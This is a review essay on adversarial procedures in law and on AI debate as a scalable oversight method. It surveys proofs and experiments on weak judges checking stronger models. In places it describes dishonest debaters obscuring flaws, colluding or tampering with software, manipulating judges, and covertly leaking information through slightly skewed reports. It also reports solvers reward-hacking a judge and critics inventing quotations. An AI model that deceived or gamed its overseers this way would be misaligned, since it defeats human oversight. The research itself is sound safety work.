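Some parties can pay to distort evidence, for instance by hiring a more pliable expert. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models a damages case in which testifying has a fixed cost and each further exaggeration costs more than the last. Suppose everyone expects damages of 10 and the fixed cost is 1. If the true damages are between 9 and 11, neither side testifies and the arbiter awards 10. If they are about 12.1, the plaintiff claims 13, and the arbiter, who knows how much plaintiffs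 exaggerate, awards 12.1. The arbiter isn't fooled, but the plaintiff still pays to exaggerate because an honest claim would have brought her less than 11.5.

Emons and Fluet compare this contest with an arbiter who chooses how many parties to hear. The arbiter does better than the contest if he cares either very much or very little about accuracy, because he can choose between bearing the cost of testimony and accepting more mistakes. In between, the contest can do better. Either way, he has to know how much lying costs the parties, because he could infer nothing from a claim if exaggeration cost them nothing.

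The economist Gordon Tullock criticised adversarial proceedings for encouraging duplicated work and misleading evidence. In the simplest models of such contests, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If victory is worth 100 to each side, each spends 25 and wins half the time, as it would if neither had spent anything. If one side can produce arguments at half the other's cost, it wins two-thirds of the time, regardless of who is right. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that a given level of justice costs society less under the adversarial procedure. But each side's spending on investigation then depends mainly on its wealth, which can produce large inequalities. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the state controls the spending.

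### What a contest between AI systems would need

The parties' interests have to be opposed on the facts that matter. In AI debate, a developer can reward each system only for winning, so that the two systems are opposed over the verdict, as Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates are. The systems may still share other interests. For example, if a company trains both to avoid embarrassing it, both may leave out the same damaging fact.

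People who consult chatbots from several companies rely on a looser kind of opposition. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults medical models whose goals combine good treatment with a preference for one company's drugs. If every drug company has a model, the biases cancel out, and an average of the models' goals matches the doctor's. Collina and colleagues prove that competition can then serve her as well as a model that fully shared her goals, provided that such a model could have led her to the best treatment. This condition isn't needed if she tries all the models and then uses only the best one. But if every model favours prescribing a drug when none is needed, no average of their goals will match hers.

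Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can match a person's goals more closely than any one of them. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the human and up to 100 rewordings of it to represent the AI systems. The best weighted mix came much closer to the "human" judgments than any single version did. However, rewording a prompt produces fairly haphazard errors, while companies with similar business models may skew their systems in the same direction. The theorems also assume that each company commits to how its model will converse and, in the main version, that the user knows these commitments and responds optimally.

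The judge must also be able to verify the evidence, for example by comparing a quotation with the original document or running a piece of code. A language model can easily invent a reference, and a judge who can't look it up is like Krishna and Morgan's judge, who hears only opinions. The opponent also needs access to the damaging facts. Two debaters who have read the same documents meet this condition more easily than two companies' chatbots, if each company keeps its test results private.

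Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out the other side's evidence with useless messages. Language models can write faster than any person can read, so a contest between them probably needs strict limits on length. The debaters should also be about equally persuasive, or the judge may reward skill instead of truth.

*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a trial in which one side can question the other to suggest that it withheld evidence. If the questioned side cannot reply, the questioning doesn't make the verdict more accurate for a given body of evidence. It also leads both sides to put less work into finding evidence, so verdicts get worse overall. A right of reply makes the verdict more accurate for the evidence at hand, but each side still has less reason to look for evidence than without cross-examination.

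## Proofs that a weak judge can check stronger AI debaters

An AI system's answer may rest on more steps than anyone could read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to find the step that a human should check. The two systems narrow their disagreement until it is simple enough for a human judge to settle. The proposal depends on their central claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Later theorists have mostly worked on when this is true.

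Suppose one AI system, the claimant, states the total of 1,024 numbers, and another, the challenger, disputes it. The claimant gives the sums of the first 512 numbers and the last 512, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these sums must be wrong. The challenger picks a wrong one, and the claimant splits it into two sums of 256 numbers. Each round halves the disputed range, so after ten rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks the claimed value against the list. The judge does ten additions instead of 1,023. If the original total is right, the claimant can give true sums in every round and win whichever halves the challenger picks.

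A list of about a million numbers takes only twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a huge limit. The judge adds up the claimant's figures along the way and tests one number at the end.

### What the theorem guarantees

Irving and colleagues proved that debate before a polynomial-time judge can answer any question in the class PSPACE if each debater uses the best strategy available against the other. A polynomial-time judge is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is which side can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns.

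A judge who hears a single unopposed message can check only answers to questions in a class called NP, where a "yes" comes with a proof the judge can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku is such a proof. To prove that Black can force a win at Go, the message would have to give Black's answer to every possible move by White, and the number of lines of play multiplies with each turn. If a strong player takes White's side, that player picks the most dangerous line, so a single game is evidence about all the others. The judge only has to know the rules and count the score. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE, the class of questions that debate can settle, is larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

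Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge can also reach PSPACE without a second debater, by questioning one powerful system and choosing some of the questions at random. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that his result fails when the answer depends on a black box, meaning something the judge can consult but can't write out as a program. Human judgment is such a black box, so the theoretical case for a second debater is strongest for questions that depend on it, such as whether a contract is clear.

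### A defence the honest side can afford

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest side may need an impractically large number of steps to defend a true answer. Doubly-efficient debate was introduced in 2023 to fix this. The honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if its opponent has unlimited power, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the task is. In the simplest version, the claimant writes out every step of its work, the challenger points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Human raters could check a long contract this way by reading a few sentences.

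People don't always agree, so in another version the claimant predicts how they would judge. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The claimant leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

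This version needs a limit, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call K, on how far small errors in the predictions can shift the final answer. If every prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of a given final answer may change by at most K points. The number of human judgments grows with the square of K but not with the length of the task. With K equal to 1, the formula in the paper gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A tighter proof could probably reduce this a good deal.

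The claimant must also write out a complete argument that people could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, such an argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system itself reaches the answer in a few steps. Halving avoids this problem because the debaters write out only the disputed part.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Halving works on the sum because the challenger can add up each half and see which one is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a case where the challenger can't do this, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long, flawed argument that both debaters know has a false conclusion, but neither can locate the flaw.

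Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its prime factors. A dishonest claimant says that it has no factors other than 1 and itself, and splits this into two claims: there are none below some number X, and none above it. The challenger knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without finding a factor. It has to guess which one to dispute, and after repeated splits it almost always ends up disputing a true claim. When the honest side presents its own proof that factors exist, the dishonest side can likewise insist that the proof contains an error it can't locate.

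Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried that the problem had arisen when people debated physics questions about icebergs and a ball on a string. In their recipe, a debater with an answer to defend picks a related claim that is likely to be true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

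Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote two for comparison, and each had about 30 steps before they had expanded half of it. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step, a level of confidence they thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that people can rely on an argument if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it fails only when many steps are wrong.

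### Estimates in place of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. The claimant still breaks its claim into sub-claims, but the challenger only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The claimant then disputes one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The claimant gains only if it has the direction right, and its reward depends on the size of the error.

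Suppose the claimant offers eight sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The challenger gives each a one-in-eight chance of being false. Whichever sub-claim the claimant disputes is probably true, so the estimate is off by only one-eighth. If the claimant uses the same tactic on that sub-claim, the next estimate is off by about one sixty-fourth. The claimant therefore gains very little from a flaw it can't find.

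The challenger could also use low estimates to defeat a true argument. The protocol therefore protects an honest claimant only if the claimant's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the conclusion only slightly. The protocol rejects a true claim that has no stable argument. The honest claimant must also be able to answer every sub-claim correctly.

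Under these conditions, a claimant in equilibrium answers almost all questions correctly. This guarantee holds only on average, so the claimant can still get particular questions wrong. It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the claimant commits to a strategy first and the challenger then finds the best reply. The challenger needs only somewhat more computation than the claimant when each claim has few sub-claims, but the bound on its computation includes a factor of 64 for two sub-claims and about 17 million for eight.

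We can rely on a theorem's guarantee only as far as its proof has been checked. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's present authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Random checks and a worst-case guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, simpler protocol for the same class of questions. The claimant lists sub-claims and states which are true. If the challenger shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, the claimant loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on how the sub-claims support the conclusion, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

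Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that holds if most papers on a subject are sound and support it. If there are 99 papers, the claim needs at least 50. The challenger picks one of the papers that the claimant counts as support.

| Papers the claimant counts as support | Fewest it must be wrong about if the claim is false | Chance that one random pick finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
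| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

If the rules require at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error, the claimant can base its case on 66 papers but not on 50. Suppose each sub-claim has 99 sub-claims of its own, down to three levels. Each run of the debate then has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of exposing a false answer. About 300 runs, each ending in one human judgment, would expose it 99% of the time. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom level would take about 970,000 judgments.

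The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is a dominant strategy: each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also proved that when debaters and judge can consult human judgment only one question at a time, no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer judgments without further assumptions about those judgments.

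When every step of an argument has to be right, the protocol is no better than having the judge check every step. In the sum of 1,024 numbers, a challenger that can't do the additions has to pick a half at random each time, and ten random picks may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the wrong number. Long mathematical proofs have the same problem, but the protocol works well for conclusions supported by plenty of overlapping evidence.

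Random checks also make the second debater less important. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the challenger needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater and has the judge question a single system. According to Li and colleagues, this result applies when the answer would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments behind it, or when those judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The computation also has to be fixed in advance, whereas debaters can break up a problem as they go. A second debater is probably most useful when it knows something about where the error is.

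### What the proofs assume about questions, judges and debaters

All the debate protocols need questions that break down into steps a person can judge. Experts often know things that they can't justify in this way. A doctor who has seen hundreds of patients may recognise a rare disease but have no argument that a layperson could follow. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many answers that they couldn't prove to a layperson with the same confidence in a reasonable time. In a debate, the judge may reject such answers or, if careless, reward a simpler argument for a wrong one.

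The 2018 theorem assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake. Even a rare mistake can be serious if a debater can steer towards it. Suppose the judge of the 1,024 numbers always misreads one 31 as 37. A claimant that knows this can state a total that is 6 too high and attribute the excess to that number. The challenger correctly traces the error there, but the judge reads 37 and sides with the claimant, so misreading just one of the 1,024 numbers can make the judge wrong about the total every time.

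Irving and colleagues worried about a similar weakness, people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggested training judges, giving better judges more weight, or taking a majority vote, although a vote won't help if all the judges share the belief. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when human judgments are wrong on some questions.

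The debaters must also not cooperate. Rewarding each one only for winning may not be enough to prevent this. Irving and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the software so that both debaters win forever. A system might also manipulate the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that short statements would make manipulation harder, and that the other debater would win by exposing the attempt. Some of the 2023 protocols add a form of cross-examination in which the judge or a debater questions separate copies of a system and looks for inconsistencies. The copies must not be able to communicate, or they could coordinate their answers.

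### Correct verdicts and other influence

Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorems only cover the claim under debate. A system defending a true claim can usually choose between several winning arguments. For instance, it could show that one company's medicine is safe using evidence that also makes a rival's medicine look dangerous. The judge would reach the right verdict on the first medicine, but would also form a view of the rival's that nobody had contested.

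Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, proved that a version of this is possible in the 2023 protocol, where the claimant predicts how people would judge each step. A prediction only has to be close to the raters' answer. With K equal to 1, it can be off by almost 0.0017. Instead of 0.750, the claimant could report 0.751 when some hidden fact is true and 0.749 when it is false. One such report reveals very little, but they show that the information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without making the claimant lose the debate.

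The result shows that a debater may have a hidden purpose even when the verdict is right and the individual reports are accurate. It doesn't show that anyone would change their mind, because their measure counts information present in the debate whether or not the judge notices it. Holland and colleagues propose checking whether a debater's reports lean persistently away from human judgments over many rounds. This reduces the leak but gives the judge more work, and other information may still get through. The check also wouldn't catch a debater that selects true but one-sided evidence.

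### People who make mistakes when checking

In most of the debate theorems, human judgments define what counts as correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for human mistakes. A single AI system makes a claim, and a human reviewer asks it for details and checks them. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

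Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system answers. Choosing the check at random can provide this. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 200 requirements, checking one at random finds the conflict with probability 1/200. Some tasks allow much better checks. To test whether an AI system has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a reviewer can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes far less work than redoing the multiplication, and a wrong answer fails the test at least half the time.

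More tests catch more false claims, but they also give the reviewer more chances to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose the reviewer carries out each of these tests correctly 98% of the time. If a claim must pass five tests, the reviewer accepts about 90% of true claims and at most about 3.5% of false ones. If it must pass ten, the reviewer accepts only about 82% of true claims and at most about 0.1% of false ones. Reviewers make more mistakes when they are tired, so a long review can end up both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones.

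Zhang and colleagues find conditions under which several small checks are reliable but one large check with the same total effort is not. Each small check has to be easy enough to make up for there being more of them. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

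They also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult science and general-knowledge problems. Answers that the questioning model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't measure how often a human reviewer makes mistakes, which anyone applying the theory would need to know.

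### From ideal play to trained models

A theorem about optimal play describes what the best strategies would achieve, but developers have to find those strategies through training, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that training would reliably find them. They described how training could instead cycle. Both models become honest and lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. A model that plays almost optimally may also not be close to honest. Irving and colleagues hoped that such models would miss arguments rather than mislead the judge, but admitted that they had no strong reason to expect this.

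The judge may also be absent once the models are in use. Irving and colleagues allow a developer to skip the debate and take the model's answer directly. Under the 2023 protocol, the challenger still checks each answer, but no human does, and users trust the answer unless the challenger objects. Their protection depends on whether the challenger still objects to errors unlike those in its training.

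The 2025 protocol offers a partial test of whether training has worked. If the claimant can't make stable arguments from sub-claims it can answer, its average reward should fall below a known threshold. But this shortfall can be very hard to detect. If each level of the argument can magnify errors in its sub-claims fourfold and there are five levels, the theorem guarantees a reliably honest claimant an average reward of only about 1/4,096, while the last round alone can add or subtract up to 1. The test also requires a challenger that plays close to its best, because a claimant can earn a high reward with false answers against a weak one.

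## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a weaker judge

To test debate, an experimenter needs questions whose answers she knows and a judge who doesn't know them. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, describes the usual design. Two debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time. The judge hasn't read the story, but the debaters can show verified quotations from it.

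The experimenter then compares debate with simpler arrangements. In one, the judge answers alone. In another, called consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer with no opponent. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy stands in for the common way of training models on human ratings, where people rate an answer without hearing the case against it.

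In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used people as both debaters and judges. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Khan and colleagues used models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. When weaker models were the judges, they were right 48% of the time without help and 76% after a debate.

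The judges in both experiments could not read the story, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying quotations. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton added tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant was assigned an answer to defend. It also beat the judge working alone on tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

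### When the judge can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that can see both the problem and the proposed answer. The experiments used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. After both argued, a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

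| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Correct verdicts in debate where the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 | 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 | 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 | 91% |
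| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 | 100% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than a judge who saw only the answer, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the arguments instead of testing them. Adding a critic seemed to discourage checking. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

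Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that gained were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the difference. The gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. For instance, a critic could name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could work through that input. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges in these three pairings reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time.

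The gains are in macro-F1, a score that averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Elasky and his co-authors chose it because accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge that accepts everything. If the proposer is right 60% of the time, such a judge is 60% accurate but never catches a mistake. A reader objected online that macro-F1 is also biased. If half of all answers are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of the answers and about 0.40 when it accepts 90% of them, though it is right half the time either way. Since consultancy makes judges more likely to accept an answer, macro-F1 could favour debate even if debate didn't help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

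The researchers agreed that this was a problem and recalculated their results. Debate had raised plain accuracy by about 11 points in both logic pairings and by 7.6 points in the larger Qwen pairing, with no reliable change in the other two. The measure had therefore exaggerated some of the gains but hadn't created them. The reader also pointed out that a critic who is free to agree is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent, and the researchers accepted this too. Their results therefore provide little evidence about critics who are rewarded for objecting.

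### Letting the judge check a few facts

In a small informal experiment with Llama models, a judge that could verify some of the debaters' claims surprisingly did worse than one that could verify none. The experimenter wrote 106 questions about three fictional continents and had an honest and a dishonest debater argue over each question three times. Both debaters had a description of the continent. The judge didn't, but it could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims.

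| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest side wins, larger judge | Dishonest side wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The model that answered the judges' questions caused some of the errors. One judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the model answered "no", which damaged the honest side's case. Other errors came from the judge's choice of question. The judge would confirm a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trust that debater on everything else. The larger judge made no mistakes when it could ask 20 questions, though the experimenter tried this on only 39 debates.

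A better fact-checker would remove some of these errors. But the experiment also departs from the theory of debate because the judge had to find the step that matters without help. In the protocols that Irving and colleagues and later theorists designed, the debaters or a random draw lead the judge to that step.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before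 the debate and again after it. About half of the people started with a false belief about the technology, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the group that only read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the debate group started below chance and would have reached about 50% by guessing at random. The percentages also imply only about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be luck.

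Two other groups read a debate and then discussed it. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points before the discussion began, though neither rise was statistically significant by itself. But accuracy rose in all three groups, on average from about 48% to 58%, so debate probably helped people, though by less than the headline figure.

Most models that judged the same debates did not become more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debates and 79% after them, though this drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. In other tests, the experimenters instructed models to start from a true or a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, and the debate made it slightly more likely to be wrong when it started from a false belief.

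Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Most people knew little about these technologies, while the models' training data probably included the facts, so the models had less to learn. A model instructed to hold a false belief may answer incorrectly because it is following its instructions, even if it has the correct information. It was told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

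The gap in ability between judge and debater may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too similar to the debaters to learn from them, and the small models may be too weak to follow their arguments. Carro and colleagues call this explanation tentative, because they didn't vary the gap separately and people differ from models in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often after a debate than the people were, so the results don't mean that people are better judges.

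Combining several people's verdicts was more accurate than relying on one person's. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss a debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion.

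### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and a person who hears it debate a copy of itself picks the right answer 80% of the time. If the experimenter instead has the AI argue alone, as a consultant, and assigns it the wrong answer half the time, a person who always trusts the consultant is right only 50% of the time, so debate seems much better. In open consultancy, where the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is right, the same person is right 90% of the time, and debate seems not to be worth the effort.

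Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that experimenters should include open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no published test in which human judges with a frontier model did better under an oversight method than under open consultancy. They also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, people who talked to the chatbot for longer were less likely to be right. Many participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's, a strategy that improves the score even if people can't spot the chatbot's mistakes.

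Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them talk to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people using it were right only 69% of the time. Others also read a one-turn debate, with a short argument for each answer. They were right 73% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's accuracy alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each freelancer saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time.

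The freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it and took this as confirmation. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. This was not a full debate, in which an opponent has a reason to point out contradicting evidence, but it shows that people given time, the internet and a warning that the AI is sometimes wrong may still fail to find its mistakes.

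Debate can outperform consultancy and still be no better than showing the judge the proposed solution alone. Elasky and his co-authors later added mathematics problems to their tests. With gpt-oss-120B as debater and gpt-oss-20B as judge, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, without speeches. Adding a critic had done little more than make up for the loss caused by letting the proposer argue unopposed.

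Open consultancy is the right comparison for someone who wants the most correct answers from a model that is trying to be honest. It is less suitable for testing protection against a dishonest model, whose few errors may be the ones that matter most. Assigning a consultant the wrong side half the time is a crude way to imitate a dishonest model, but debate has to work in that case too. An experiment that reports both comparisons can show how much accuracy debate loses when the model is honest and how much it protects the judge when the model is dishonest.

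### Does persuasive skill help the true side?

Learning to persuade might make debaters better at explaining the truth or better at defending falsehoods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI systems have become, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. For the policy conversations, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British political issue before and after discussing it with a person or an AI system.

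The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't improve their results significantly. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

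Much of the advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate. Nobody argued the other side, and a political opinion has no ground truth, so the results don't show whether an AI system could defend a falsehood against an equally skilled opponent. If two copies of one model debate, neither should have much advantage in skill, and the true side should win if it has better evidence that the judge can recognise.

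Experiments with stories hidden from the judge support this. Khan and colleagues found that making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training models to win debates had the same effect, while training them to persuade as consultants did not. In these experiments, however, a debater with the right answer could usually find a quotation to support it, and the judge could trust that the quotation was real. Persuasive skill may help the false side more when the judge has no such evidence.

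### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Judging is harder during training, because a model can practise against the judge thousands of times and learn its weaknesses. Models often learn to get high scores without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

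Without debate, the judge rewarded solutions it thought were right. With debate, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the solver received a lower one. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

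Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate's stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but it also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent project with less capable models and easier problems, where the solver improved but the critic learned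 to win with spurious objections.

In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often fooled the judge by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. With the ordinary judge, a reply made no difference, as Elasky and colleagues also found in experiments without training. Extra rounds may therefore be worthwhile only when the judge is very weak.

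Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions received more reward. This happened with and without a critic, though the judge again stayed reliable for longer with one. They describe this as a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired a dishonest goal during earlier training might be much harder to correct than one that had only been told to be dishonest.

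### Questions that nobody can check

Kenton and colleagues could see the solver's accuracy falling because they had an answer key. On a question that no person can answer, a developer would see only the rising reward, which looks like progress. Every accuracy figure in these experiments likewise comes from questions that somebody had already answered. Applying these figures to harder, unanswered questions requires assuming that the results would be similar.

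This assumption may not hold. When a problem has a known answer, a critic can often refute a wrong one briefly and decisively, for example with an input that crashes a program or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. But a flawed research plan may have no single fault that a critic can demonstrate in 100 words. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when the question is partly a matter of judgment.

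Hiding a story from a judge also doesn't imitate a judge who couldn't understand it. Someone who can't follow an advanced proof, for example, gains little from seeing the disputed line.

Shared mistakes can undermine a debate as well as a vote. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters were instances of the same model, and the judge came from the same model family. If the debaters and the judge all made the same mistake, the critic would not challenge it, and nobody would notice it without an answer key.

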